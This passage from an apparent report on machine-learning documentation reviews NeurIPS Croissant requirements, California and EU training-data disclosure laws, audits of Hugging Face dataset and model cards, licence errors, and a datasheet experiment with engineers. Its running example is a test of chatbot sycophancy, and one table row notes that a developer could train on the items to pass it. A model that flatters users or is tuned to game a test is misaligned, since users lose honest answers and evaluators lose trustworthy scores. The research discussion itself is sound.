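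Other studies found similar gaps. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) cites interviews with 45 practitioners at 28 organisations, who named documentation as one of the biggest challenges in putting machine learning into production. It proposes software that nudges data scientists to write documentation while they build the model, rather than a rule requiring them to. Miceli, Yang and colleagues did fieldwork at two data-processing companies and held 30 interviews. They report that companies leave many of the judgements behind industrial image data undocumented.

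Heger's study supports the claim that voluntary documentation fails, but it also suggests that people might respond to a rule with minimal answers. The researchers had asked for the forms, so the exercise resembled a mild requirement, and most people gave the shortest answers they could.

### Too many forms

A common form would make dataset documents easier to compare. For *Right the Docs*, Reid and Williams (2023) interviewed 13 people who work with voice data or similar recordings and examined the documents of nine voice datasets. A developer who wants a speech recogniser to work for women as well as men needs to know how many of each a dataset contains. Reid and Williams found that the documents recorded such details in fragmented ways, so practitioners couldn't readily compare the datasets.

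Researchers have made this worse by proposing more forms. *From Reflection to Repair* (Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 publications on dataset documentation, of which 51 proposed a tool or framework. Thirty-one of those appeared between 2022 and 2024. Only two described both consulting the people affected and building their views into the design. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues argue that the tools put the burden on individuals, who often can't get the information a form requires, such as what a contractor paid its workers. They want institutions to take on more of the work.

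Some published documents are already good. Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025), in *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, selected ten datasheets and ten model cards (the equivalent document for a trained model) that they expected to be of high quality. They found a good deal that software engineers could turn into system requirements. Even these documents were repetitive and uneven in detail. When asked whether a list of errors existed, one team answered, "Not at present, but we will create one as necessary".

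### Croissant and the NeurIPS rules

Croissant, a format from the industry consortium MLCommons, has the strongest backing of the common documentation formats. A Croissant file is a machine-readable text file. Its core fields give the dataset's name, web address, licence, files and columns, so that software can load the data without a person working out the layout. An extension adds responsible-AI fields covering matters such as limitations, bias and suitable uses.

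NeurIPS (2026) requires both core and responsible-AI fields from anyone who submits a dataset to its Evaluations and Datasets Track. Authors have to give reviewers access to the data, upload a Croissant file with the paper, and make the dataset public if the conference accepts the paper. Harvard Dataverse, Kaggle, Hugging Face and OpenML generate the core fields automatically, but authors have to fill in the responsible-AI fields themselves. NeurIPS may reject a paper that leaves them out. The track's chairs, Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026), gave a milder warning in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, that reviewers would see a flag on such submissions.

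There are eight required fields. The last column of the table gives useful answers for the 1,000 items from the generator of mistaken opinions.

| Field | What NeurIPS asks for | A useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Limitations | Gaps, quality problems, uses the creators advise against | Nine of 40 combinations of topic and pressure have fewer than ten items. Nothing on medicine, law or personal finance. Not suitable as the only training data. |
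| Biases | What appears too often or too rarely, and the likely effect | The user is wrong in every item and always applies strong pressure. |
| Personal or sensitive information | Which kinds appear | None about real people. |
| Use cases | What the data measures, the evidence for that, and which uses the creators have and haven't validated | Comparing chatbots on whether they correct factual mistakes. A colleague found the user clearly wrong in 96 of 100 items. Other languages untested. |
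| Social impact | Benefits, risks and precautions | Helps expose chatbots that flatter users. A developer could train on the items to pass the test. |
| Synthetic data | Yes or no | Yes |
| Source datasets | Links to the data or seeds it came from | None. We wrote the topic list ourselves. |
| Provenance | How the creators collected, cleaned and labelled the data, and who or what did the work | Model W wrote 1,640 items. Model F rejected 590, and we removed 50 duplicates. |

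Creators therefore have to address intended use directly, including construct validity, and coverage comes up under both limitations and biases. No field is devoted to style or diversity. The closest equivalent is an instruction in NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, an online form for filling in the fields. Creators of synthetic data should report how closely it resembles real data, and whether models trained or tested on it perform about as well as they would with real data. The result from the classifier that separated generated items from human ones with 86% accuracy would be a suitable entry.

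NeurIPS requires authors to state whether a dataset contains synthetic data, but only encourages them to describe in detail how it was generated. Under provenance, they can document "the seeds or prompts used or the synthetic data generator used", so an author could comply by naming the generator and keeping the prompts private.

An earlier version of the NeurIPS guidelines listed twenty responsible-AI fields, to be filled in "where relevant". The final version cut them to eight, made all eight compulsory and added the question about synthetic data. The list no longer includes the plan for maintaining the dataset.

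The rules fit generators less well than datasets. The NeurIPS call for papers lists data generators as welcome submissions and requires their authors to release the code. But authors who contribute a program and not a fixed dataset don't need to host any data, and the eight answers are compulsory only for submissions that contribute a dataset. If the generator of mistaken opinions were submitted alone, its creators would apparently have to publish their prompts, as part of the code, but not a Croissant file describing limitations and uses. They would still have to explain in the paper what claims the generator supports, but a user searching a hosting platform by its Croissant fields wouldn't find that explanation.

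### Laws on training data

Two laws apply more widely than any conference's rules, but they cover people who offer AI models and systems, not people who release datasets. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues note that the US federal government has called for better data documentation without specifying a form or checking compliance, and that states have begun to legislate instead.

California's Assembly Bill 2013, signed in September 2024, covers developers who make a generative AI system available to the public in the state and anyone who substantially modifies such a system, for example by fine-tuning it. The law as enacted gave them until 1 January 2026 to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites. The summary must include the sources or owners of the data, the number and types of data points, whether copyright protects any of the data, and how the developer cleaned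 it.

Developers must also state whether they used synthetic data generation, but they don't have to explain why or name the model that generated the data. They can give the number of data points as a general range. The law requires them to describe how the datasets serve the AI system's purpose, but not what the datasets are suitable for or which people or subjects the data leaves out.

xAI sued to block the law at the end of December 2025, arguing among other things that it would force the company to disclose trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The dispute shows why a legislature might require only summaries. The details that would help downstream users most, such as the exact sources and how the developer selected from them, are also the ones competitors would want.

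In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on, and the European Commission published a template for it in July 2025. Providers list their public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. Larger providers name the top 10% of scraped domains by amount of content taken. Providers also name the general-purpose models that produced their synthetic data if those models are on the market, whereas California requires them to disclose only whether they used synthetic data. The template covers the languages in the data but not intended use.

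Under the Act, providers of models released from 2 August 2025 onwards had to publish a summary on release, while those with older models had until 2 August 2027. The Commission's power to fine providers was due to start on 2 August 2026, a year after the obligation began.

Neither law would require the creators of the generator of mistaken opinions to document anything, since they release no model. But if the pharmacy chain fine-tuned its chatbot on the 1,000 items and offered it to customers in California, it could count as a developer and have to disclose that it had used synthetic data. That disclosure would give customers less information than the dataset's Croissant file.

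### Automating the answers

Documentation requirements take time to meet, which creates demand for software that does the work. Participants in Heger's study wanted forms to be filled in automatically wherever possible. They expected this to save effort, and some thought it would also be more accurate, because automatic entries would update when the data changed. One worried that a document written two years ago would no longer be true. Others said they would accept more questions if a program could answer them.

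Research has also moved towards automation. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues classed 25 of the 51 tools they reviewed as manual, 17 as hybrid and nine as automated, and the last two groups grew as language models improved. Automation can save considerable time. They cite an estimate of six to 24 hours to create a template for FactSheets, an IBM documentation form, and about a minute or less for a program to analyse an existing dataset document.

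Gebru and colleagues objected that automation removes reflection, which assumes that people who answer by hand actually reflect. Heger's interviews partly support this assumption. Several participants found the exercise thought-provoking, and one kept thinking of other datasets to which the questions applied. But participants generally did not connect the questions to the harm their data might cause until the interviewers prompted them, after which some did so easily. A short explanation beside the question might therefore encourage more reflection than a ban on automation would.

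Heger and colleagues recommend letting software handle simple tasks, such as extracting metadata, attaching privacy approvals and signalling when an entry needs an update, but they also advise, "Don't automate away responsibility". The NeurIPS procedure roughly follows this advice, since platforms fill in the file structure and authors fill in limitations and uses.

Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues add that automation often moves the work instead of removing it. Someone has to check what the software wrote and maintain the reference data it relies on. Automation can also change which questions a form contains. Tools designed for quick fixes tended to keep fields that a program can read easily, and one compact version of the datasheet dropped the questions meant to prompt reflection.

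Language models also make careless answers harder to spot for reviewers who judge by length and polish. In Heger's study, careless answers were easy to recognise because they consisted of "no" or a single line. An author can now ask a model for a paragraph on limitations, and it will look diligent whether or not the author has thought about them.

### Records assembled from published sources

Documentation can also be automated without involving the creators. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, argue that manual forms duplicate effort and that few people have adopted them, so they built a system that compiles records from published sources. It covers 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 5,816 models. The benchmark descriptions come from another tool, Auto-BenchmarkCards, which uses a language model to write each card from catalogues, Hugging Face pages and papers,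 and then checks the card's facts. The system shows readers which fields are empty.

One signal is completeness, the share of 28 fields that are filled in. The median benchmark scored 10.7%, equivalent to three fields. Reuel and colleagues conclude that benchmark documentation is thin.

The 10.7% median depends heavily on how many benchmarks have a card from Auto-BenchmarkCards. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a card scored 93% and the rest 11%. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a card, so the median benchmark has none. If the project generated cards for the others and the same pattern held, the median would rise to about 93% even if creators published nothing more. The 10.7% is therefore a poor measure of what creators have published, though it is a fair measure of what this system holds.

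The automatic matching also adds errors, because the system has to recognise the same benchmark when sources spell its name differently. When Reuel and colleagues checked a sample by hand, 98.3% of model matches were correct, but only 77.4% of benchmark matches were. A reader could therefore see a good description attached to the wrong benchmark.

Other results from the system better support a requirement. In 180 cases, a model's developer and an outside party had both reported the model's score on the same benchmark. On average, the outside parties' records filled 16.6% of the basic fields needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature setting, while the developers' records filled none. The developers knew the settings, so a lack of information can't explain the gap.

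Reuel and colleagues warn that developers could present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation, when it reflects only how much of the form is filled in. The system therefore gives no grades or pass marks, though they admit that they can't prevent this misreading. The fact check has a related weakness, because it tests whether an entry is accurate but not whether it leaves out something more important. On the generator's card, the entry "a second model removes opinions that are not clearly wrong" would pass, even if the card never mentioned that this filter had removed most of the football category.

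They also worry that a widely used form will make one idea of complete documentation the standard. Their own form draws on literature that concentrates on English and on the most capable models. Bender and Friedman imagine a more severe version of this problem, a future in which strict compulsory fields drive out papers from under-represented regions.

### Informative answers or minimal ones

There appears to be no before-and-after study of any of these rules. Authors first had to complete the eight fields in May 2026, and NeurIPS announced its decisions on 24 September, so researchers have had little time to compare the new files with earlier documentation. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues found that the papers introducing the documentation forms generally gave no evidence that the forms made datasets more transparent, although later studies tested a few of the better-known ones.

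Comparing documents from before and after the rule would also be hard to interpret, because in the same year NeurIPS renamed the track, widened its scope from datasets to evaluation in general and made anonymous review the default. Better documents in 2026 could come from a different mix of authors. A stronger design would take datasets from the same teams before and after the rule, hide the dates, and ask judges whether each document let them decide if the dataset suited a specific use.

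The limited evidence gives some reason for doubt. NeurIPS had already asked for documentation in earlier years, and a study of its datasets track, cited by Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues, found that the documentation varied widely in thoroughness. The new rule is more specific, but the checks remain light. NeurIPS's validator tests whether the file is well formed, whether the required fields are present and whether a program can load the records, but it does not assess the quality of the answers. According to the guidelines, reviewers, too, "will check for its presence".

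Suppose the generator's creators wrote "Users should consider the dataset's limitations" under limitations and "Research on sycophancy" under use cases. Judging by the validator's published checks, the file would pass. A reviewer might object, but reviewers also have to examine the paper, dataset and code, and may know less than the authors about where the data fails. The editor's instructions ask for more detail. For example, they tell authors to describe the actual distribution of annotators instead of saying that the data "may contain demographic bias". But authors can ignore this advice without triggering an error.

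A yes-or-no answer about whether synthetic data was used is useful even from an author who puts in no effort, because it needs no elaboration and a false answer would be a clear misstatement. The auditing method of Wu and colleagues needed twenty purpose-built classifiers to guess the same fact with 87% accuracy. Questions about source datasets and licences are similar. But the value of answers about limitations and use cases lies in their detail, and people outside the team cannot easily tell when something is missing.

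Documentation rules could lead to better answers to questions that need detail if the people who can refuse approval could also check the answers. NeurIPS reviewers have one chance to refuse a paper, before publication. They could ask for the rejected items as well as the rejection rate, or pick one stated limitation and look for it in the data. Participants in Heger's study said they would write more if it sped up an approval, which suggests that a company's internal reviewers could get better answers the same way. Legislators have a harder task, because regulators can't check a summary of training data against data that the developer keeps private.

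The common form would help the user at the pharmacy chain most at the start of her search. A program could read thousands of Croissant files and return every synthetic dataset with a licence that suits her. But she would still depend on what a dataset's creators chose to write under limitations to learn that it contains nothing about medicines.

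## What published documentation leaves out

The user at the pharmacy chain will often find that the creators wrote nothing. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, collected all 24,065 datasets that Hugging Face hosted on 16 March 2023. About 58% had a card file, but nearly half of those files were empty, so only 7,433 datasets (30.9%) had a card with any text. Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, found a similar share in July 2022, 28.5% of 6,758 datasets, when the site was less than a third of its March 2023 size.

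Users notice the gap less than these figures suggest, because most of them want the same few datasets. In Yang's data, 82 datasets accounted for 80% of all downloads, and datasets with cards accounted for 95.0% of downloads. Someone who wants a more obscure dataset, such as a set of machine-written questions about medicines, probably won't get a card with it.

Nobody appears to have repeated the count since, and Hugging Face now hosts more than 500,000 public datasets, according to *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026). For models, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) gives a more recent figure. It examines machine-readable inventories of what went into models on Hugging Face and finds that only 39.35% of the inventories contained any information about datasets.

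Documentation can have gaps because its creators skipped a question, answered it without giving any information, or used a template that omits it. Most audits catch only the skipped questions, because it is much easier to check whether a section exists than whether it is useful.

### Popular datasets have fuller cards

Hugging Face's dataset card template in 2023 had five sections: description, structure, creation, considerations for using the data, and additional information. Yang and colleagues counted a card as complete if it had all five headings with something under each. By that standard, 86.0% of the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets were complete, compared with 7.9% of the cards for datasets that nobody had downloaded.

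These figures don't show that good cards attract users. A creator whose dataset already has thousands of users gets questions from them and has a reason to write down the answers. Large organisations also have the staff to write cards and the reputation that brings downloads. In Yang's data, cards from universities and research labs averaged 427 words, compared with 180 for individual academics.

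Yang and colleagues also ranked datasets against others from the same period and field, and the higher-ranked ones still had longer cards. Age and subject therefore can't fully explain the difference, but reputation could, and so could popularity that came before the card.

Yang and colleagues then tried to estimate the effect of a single section. They trained a language model to predict a dataset's download rank, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the text of its card. When they deleted the usage instructions from 567 cards, the average prediction fell from 0.392 to 0.373. But they changed no real cards, so they did not test how users would respond. If popular datasets tend to have usage instructions, the model will lower its prediction when the instructions disappear, whether or not the instructions affect downloads. They suggest a randomised trial as the next step. Liang, Rajani and colleagues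 (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, did change real cards, although these were cards for models, not datasets.

The correlation may also not extend very far. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues read 321 dataset cards and found no significant difference in content between the more downloaded half and the less downloaded half. The top 100 are only about 1% of the cards in Yang's study, so documentation may be unusually thorough at the top and similar everywhere else.

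### Headings and the text under them

Counting headings can greatly overstate how much documentation exists, because a creator who copies the template has every heading before writing any text. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues also read 378 model cards and found a heading for intended use in 52.4% of them. In 31% of all the cards, that heading had nothing under it, so only about a fifth had any text on intended use.

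Yang and colleagues checked whether sections had content, but not what that content was. Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, looked for specific information. They read the download pages of 25 popular datasets from each of four sites (Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the UCI Machine Learning Repository) and recorded whether each of about 40 items of information was present, absent or not applicable. They presented the study at a conference in 2023, so the data are older than the 2025 date suggests.

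Of the 25 Hugging Face datasets, only three had information about bias or offensive content, and only two advised against any particular use. Yet Yang and colleagues counted the considerations section, where such information belongs, as filled in on at least 86 of the top 100 cards. The studies used different dates and criteria, but those differences probably don't explain the whole gap. Many of the sections counted as filled in probably contained very little.

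Section length is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In the top 100 cards, the description took up 36.2% of the text and the structure 33.6%, while considerations for using the data took up 2.1%. But a long table of column names reduces every other section's share. Where creators filled in the considerations section, it averaged 98 words, which is 2.1% of a card of about 4,700 words. A short section can also be good. The entry on intended use for the generator of mistaken opinions is useful and has only about 130 words.

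Yang and colleagues write in their discussion that only about 2% of cards contain the considerations section, but their table puts it at 8% of all cards. They apparently confused the share of text with the share of cards. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues found content in that section in 9% of the cards they read, so the two methods agree about ordinary datasets, and the doubt is about the popular ones.

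### Questions that creators skip

Dataset creators skip some questions far more often than others. Rondina and colleagues found a description of the items on 92% of the pages, the number of items on 90%, and the tasks people had already used the data for on 95%. But only 39% described how the data was sampled, cleaned or labelled, and 8% had information about who collected it and what they were paid.

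None of the 100 pages had an analysis of how the dataset might affect the people it describes, a list of corrected errors, or information about what happens to old versions. Recommended uses appeared on 62 pages and uses to avoid on two. Answers also varied widely from site to site:

| Information on the page | Hugging Face | Kaggle | OpenML | UCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended uses | 56% | 72% | 64% | 56% |
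| Uses to avoid | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sampling, cleaning or labelling | 32% | 24% | 56% | 44% |
| Missing values | 0% | 12% | 100% | 88% |
| Licence or terms of use | 48% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Updates | 100% | 52% | 0% | 0% |

Rondina and colleagues attribute many of the extreme figures to the sites, because pages tend to contain the information that a site's metadata has fields for. OpenML's pages cover missing values more than Hugging Face's do, but this doesn't necessarily mean that OpenML's creators care more about them.

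The cards that Lang Oreamuno and colleagues read also had little information about where the data came from. Of these cards, 18% mentioned the people who produced the source text, 21% the people who compiled the dataset and 12% the people who labelled it.

Reid and Williams checked the documents of their nine voice datasets, including websites, papers and files inside the datasets. All nine had a summary, and eight gave the intended tasks. Eight recorded the speakers' gender, but only two recorded accent and one recorded age. None recorded dialect, the speakers' education or the languages they grew up with. So a developer can't tell from most of these documents whether a dataset covers people with a Nigerian accent. Reid and Williams chose the nine for variety, so their figures show what can be missing but not how often it is missing.

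Sometimes the information is available, but the user didn't look in the right place. One interviewee had worked with a popular voice dataset for some time before listening to it and noticing that all the voices were North American, a fact stated explicitly in the accompanying paper.

To measure how much such papers contain, Arda and colleagues had a language model fill in the 30 Croissant fields from papers about popular Hugging Face datasets, then had at least three people check every entry for 102 of the papers. Limitations appeared in 95% of those 102 and biases in 74%, far more often than on the pages that Rondina and colleagues read. But only 24% gave a licence, and 30% mentioned whether the data contained sensitive information. A user who reads only the paper or only the page will probably miss something important. The checkers started from the model's answers, so they may have missed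 what the model missed.

### Missing and mistaken licences

Licences are easier to audit than limitations, because an auditor can usually find out which licence a dataset's creators chose. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) audited the licences of 1,858 datasets from 44 popular collections that developers use to fine-tune language models. Reviewers, including legal experts, searched for each dataset's original licence and compared it with the labels on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code.

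The three sites listed no licence for between 69% and 72% of the datasets. Hugging Face listed none for 1,289 datasets, but the reviewers found that the authors had chosen a licence for 894 of them. The other 569 had a licence label, but the reviewers agreed with only 260 of the labels. They judged 288 too permissive and 21 too strict. For 164 of the 288, they could find no licence for the data at all. Mahari and colleagues suspect that contributors often applied the licence for the code in a GitHub repository to the data.

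Mahari and colleagues put the share of licences that were too permissive on Hugging Face at 27%, but this includes 217 datasets that had no label there and whose authors had restricted their use. A missing label keeps a careful company away from data that it may be free to use, while a label that is too permissive leads it to use data that it shouldn't.

The errors matter particularly for synthetic data. Of the datasets limited to non-commercial or academic use, 45.5% were synthetic, compared with less than 14% of the others. One reason is that Mahari and colleagues counted OpenAI's ban on using its output to build competing models as a restriction on commercial use. It is disputed whether the ban binds people who got the data from someone else. The user at the pharmacy chain would want to know whether the ban might apply to her, and on these sites she would have had about a one in three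 chance of finding any label.

A dataset's creator can fill in the required licence field correctly and still leave out documents that users may need to rely on the licence. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 allow almost any reuse, provided that anyone who passes the work on includes the licence text and copyright notice. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined 1,015 datasets with such labels, using Hugging Face data as of August 2025. They found that 96.5% lacked the full licence text and only 2.3% had both the text and a copyright notice. Of the GitHub applications that relied on models trained with these datasets, 74.2% had both. Jewitt and colleagues warn that reuse without these documents may fall outside the licence. Their sample includes only datasets that they could trace through a model to a public application,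 so it is weak evidence about obscure ones.

### What benchmark papers leave undefined

People who release a test have to define what it measures, but often don't do so clearly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Twenty-nine specialists answered a fixed list of questions about each paper, such as what the benchmark was meant to measure, how its creators chose the items and what evidence they gave that it works.

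Of the papers, 21.8% did not define what they measured. The reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions in the remaining papers to be contested, meaning that experts define the term in many ways or have no clear definition of it, as with "harmlessness". Only about 41% of the papers therefore had a definition that most people in the field would accept. A contested definition is still useful, because a reader who disagrees with it at least knows what the score refers to.

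Of the papers, 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity, and 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, as the trial of medical advice did. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Readers of the other 84% can't tell from the paper whether a two-point difference between models would hold with a different set of questions.

Bean and colleagues also recorded how creators chose their items, which determines coverage. In 27.0% of the papers, creators took at least some items from whatever source was easiest to get. Questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators, for example, use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so scores on them may not predict how a model handles awkward numbers. Only 17.1% drew any items at random from a defined range of tasks. Another 55.2% is more encouraging, since that is the share that defined a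 range and deliberately picked items from across it, at least in part. (Many papers used more than one method.)

These percentages depend on judgement. Two reviewers read 46 of the papers independently, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Experts may disagree about whether a definition is contested. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and nobody knows whether these are better or worse.

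### Answers that contain no information

Audits so far mostly record whether an answer exists, though a few researchers have also looked at what creators wrote. Liang and colleagues searched the 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face as of October 2022 for keywords indicating each section. A training section appeared in 74.3% of cards, limitations in 17.4%, evaluation in 15.4% and environmental impact in 2.0%. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39.0% had a limitations section.

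They then sorted the sentences in the limitations sections by theme. Across all cards, 11.6% of these sections contained a disclaimer, such as a warning that the model is not for production use. Among the 100 most popular models, 89.2% did. About 30% of the sections mentioned limitations of the training data, and that share was similar for the top 100.

Automatically generated text can still be informative. Of the 639 sections on environmental impact, 542 matched the standard wording of two model-building tools, which also estimate the carbon emissions from training. These sections gave readers an emissions figure without any effort from the creators.

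The same contrast exists in dataset cards. Yang and colleagues quote one creator who wrote that "errors, omissions and inconsistencies are expected to be found within the corpus", which is true of nearly every dataset. Another wrote that the share of female speakers is mostly below 50% across languages, which a reader can check and act on. Both answers would score the same if cards were judged by the number of sections filled in.

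Yang and colleagues also had five doctoral students score 150 cards from 0 to 5, where 1 means minimal, vague content. The average was 2.92 for the description of the dataset, 1.21 for preprocessing and 1.14 for guidance on usage. The students agreed fairly well on 30 cards that they all scored, but they judged how thorough the text looked and couldn't check whether it was true.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) rates 100 model cards on a simpler scale, which separates categories that creators covered in detail from those they only mentioned. Over 90% of the cards at least mentioned model architecture, and roughly 60% at least mentioned out-of-scope uses. Rondina and colleagues found information on out-of-scope uses on only two in 100 dataset pages, but the comparison is loose because the samples differ in date and kind.

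### Questions that no common template asks

Creators who answer every question in full can still leave out coverage, style, diversity and rejected items, because the common templates barely address them. The table lists the closest question on each topic from four templates, using the original version of the data statement and the March 2023 version of the Hugging Face template.

| Template | Coverage | Style | Diversity | Rejected items |
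|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Is it a sample from a larger set, and does it represent that set? | No question | Are there duplicates? | Did the creators remove items, and did they keep the raw data? |
| Data statement | Why did they choose these texts? | What genre? Was the language spontaneous or edited? | Who were the speakers? | No question |
| Hugging Face card | Which biases are likely? | What is the average length? | No question | No question |
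| Croissant 1.1 | Which biases and limitations are known? | No question | No question | How did they clean the data? |

The datasheet is the only one of the four with a direct question about coverage, and even that question tends to be left out. When Rondina and colleagues turned the datasheet into a checklist, they recorded whether each dataset was a sample from a larger set, but not whether the sample represented that set. They classed only 14 of the 100 datasets as samples. Almost any collection of texts or photographs is a selection from many more, so most pages probably never mentioned the larger set.

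The other cells contain only partial substitutes. Answers to the data statement's questions about genre and editing would show that the generator's items are edited messages to a chatbot, but not how easily a classifier can distinguish them from human messages. A count of duplicates would not reveal 25 rewordings of one mistake. A creator could answer the datasheet's question about removing items with "a second model removed unclear items" without saying how many.

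If the creators of the generator filled in all 17 subsections of the Hugging Face template, the card would include the message about the Great Wall as a sample item, a list of columns, the average length, Model W as the source and a citation. It would be complete under Yang's criteria, but the user at the pharmacy chain would still not know that the filter rejected 82% of the items on medieval kings, that nine of the 40 cells are nearly empty, or how the messages compare with what people really write. Unless the creators thought to mention it under "other known limitations", she would not learn that medicines are missing either.

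The same template had no subsection for uses to avoid, which may be one reason Rondina and colleagues found so few documented. The NeurIPS rules do call for them, under limitations.

Auditors build their checklists from the documentation templates, so they are unlikely to notice what the templates omit. Yang and colleagues used the Hugging Face headings, Rondina and colleagues used the datasheet, and Arda and colleagues used the Croissant fields. No audit of similar size appears to cover machine-written datasets, for which the filters and the models that wrote the text matter most. The closest evidence is the survey of synthetic medical text, which reports missing prompts and filters.

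These gaps affect some readers more than others. Readers who want the creators' considered answers can often find limitations discussed in the paper, but those who want measurements of diversity, or the rejected items so they can check the filter, will rarely find them in any document.

### Why creators leave things out

The audits only partly support practitioners' own explanation for these gaps, which is lack of time. The information that appears nearly everywhere, such as the number of items or the licence on OpenML, is often what a site collects or displays by default. But lack of time can't explain why 62 pages recommended uses and only two listed uses to avoid, since one more sentence would have taken a minute to write.

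Working out a dataset's limitations may take much longer than writing them down. Hugging Face's study of users, which Yang and colleagues cite, found that limitations were the hardest part of the card to write. Creators know what they built a dataset for, but they may never have tried it on anything else.

In other cases, the person who fills in the card never had the information. Many people upload data that somebody else made, and Hugging Face's template had a line for thanking whoever added the dataset. Several of the voice datasets consist of recordings from YouTube, TED talks or volunteers' audiobooks, so their compilers had no occasion to ask the speakers their age. Teams can also lack a record of what their own filters did. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who built CuratorKIT, write that teams often use separate tools for each stage, which makes it hard to understand why a particular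 item failed.

Legal risk gives creators a reason to stay silent about sources. Mahari and colleagues think that growing scrutiny of copyright discourages developers from acknowledging where their data came from, and the xAI lawsuit shows that some companies will go to court over disclosure. The audits offer less clear evidence. The licence errors on Hugging Face were mostly in the permissive direction, 288 against 21, but people copying a code licence by mistake could produce the same pattern as deliberate mislabelling, because code licences are usually permissive. Legal caution is easier to see in what creators do write, such as the disclaimers on popular model cards. It also can't explain why creators leave out information that carries no legal risk, such as the average similarity between items.

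Some blanks are harmless because the question doesn't apply. A set of school mathematics problems doesn't need patient consent, and a dataset without known errors doesn't need a list of corrections. Arda and colleagues found that only 4% of the papers they checked gave a method for filling in missing values, probably because most of the datasets had none to fill in. An audit that counts such blanks as failures will make documentation look worse than it is. Rondina and colleagues marked these questions as not applicable and left them out of the averages. Of their 100 datasets, 38 concerned people, and only two of those 38 had information about consent.

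A reader can't tell which of these reasons explains a blank subsection. In the cards that Lang Oreamuno and colleagues read, more than half of the subsections were empty in most cases.

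## Whether documentation changes what users do

Even complete documentation helps users only if somebody reads it and acts on it. Researchers can look for five outcomes, but they often measure an early one and draw conclusions about later ones. The user at the pharmacy chain might read the card for the generator of mistaken opinions. She might notice a problem, such as the filter's trouble with medicines. She might then choose a different test, or keep the generator but use it differently, for example by having a pharmacist check every item. Finally, the chain might get better results in deployment, meaning a chatbot that confirms fewer wrong doses.

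Later outcomes are harder to detect because fewer users reach each step. Suppose that 80 of 100 users open a card, 40 of them notice the problem, and 10 of those are free to pick another artifact. The card has changed at most 10 decisions, and perhaps fewer, since some of those 10 users might have noticed the problem without it.

### Engineers with and without a datasheet

The most direct test of reading and noticing comes from a doctoral dissertation, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (Boyd, 2020). In July 2020, Boyd gave 23 machine learning engineers, eight of them students, a set of face photographs and a client's request. The client, a national chain of jewellery shops, wanted to detect faces in its shops, then recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. Boyd also gave a datasheet to 11 of the engineers, chosen at random. All the engineers had about 25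 minutes to decide whether and how to use the photographs, and they thought aloud while Boyd recorded their voices and screens.

The study deliberately included several ethical problems. Of the 171 photographs, about 71% appeared to show men and 89% white people, so a system trained on them might work less well for women and people who aren't white. The people photographed may not have agreed to the use of their images. The datasheet mentioned both problems but left out others, such as the risk of treating shoppers as criminals because a program predicts that they will steal.

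Ten of the 11 engineers opened the datasheet without encouragement, more than Boyd had expected. Three remarked on its length and set it aside, but returned to it when they had questions about the data. The conditions favored reading, since the engineers had only a few files to look at and knew that a researcher was recording them. In ordinary work, people can miss information in the documentation, as one of Reid and Williams's interviewees did.

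Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet raised an ethical issue before anyone asked, compared with four of the 12 without one. Four of the seven raised their first issue while reading the datasheet. The other three were looking at the client's request or the photographs, so the datasheet may not have prompted those issues.

Boyd then interviewed the engineers, starting with general questions about their plans and ending with whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues. All eight of the remaining engineers without a datasheet named an issue. So did three of the remaining four with one, and the fourth had never opened it. The engineers without datasheets evidently knew enough to see a problem, but many hadn't mentioned it earlier. Boyd suggests that some may have thought the background of the data was irrelevant to their task, and that a datasheet signals that it matters.

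One engineer's session fits this explanation. The engineer jokingly dismissed much of the datasheet, then reached a question about whether anyone had analysed the dataset's impact on the people in it, which was answered "No". "Alright, now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable," the engineer said, and began to think beyond the immediate task. A one-word answer can therefore be useful if it is honest and the question is specific.

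The interviews also suggest an alternative that takes less work: asking engineers about ethical issues at some point in each project. Boyd recommends this, though she warns that people who get the same question at every meeting might start answering "no" by habit. Her experiment can't show whether a question works better than a datasheet, because she asked everyone the question.

### How much 23 people can show

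The difference between seven of 11 and four of 12 could easily be due to chance. In total, 11 engineers raised an issue unprompted and 12 did not. If datasheets made no difference, chance alone decided how many of those 11 ended up in the datasheet group. The probability that exactly $k$ of them did is

$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{11}{k}\binom{12}{11-k}}{\binom{23}{11}}.$$

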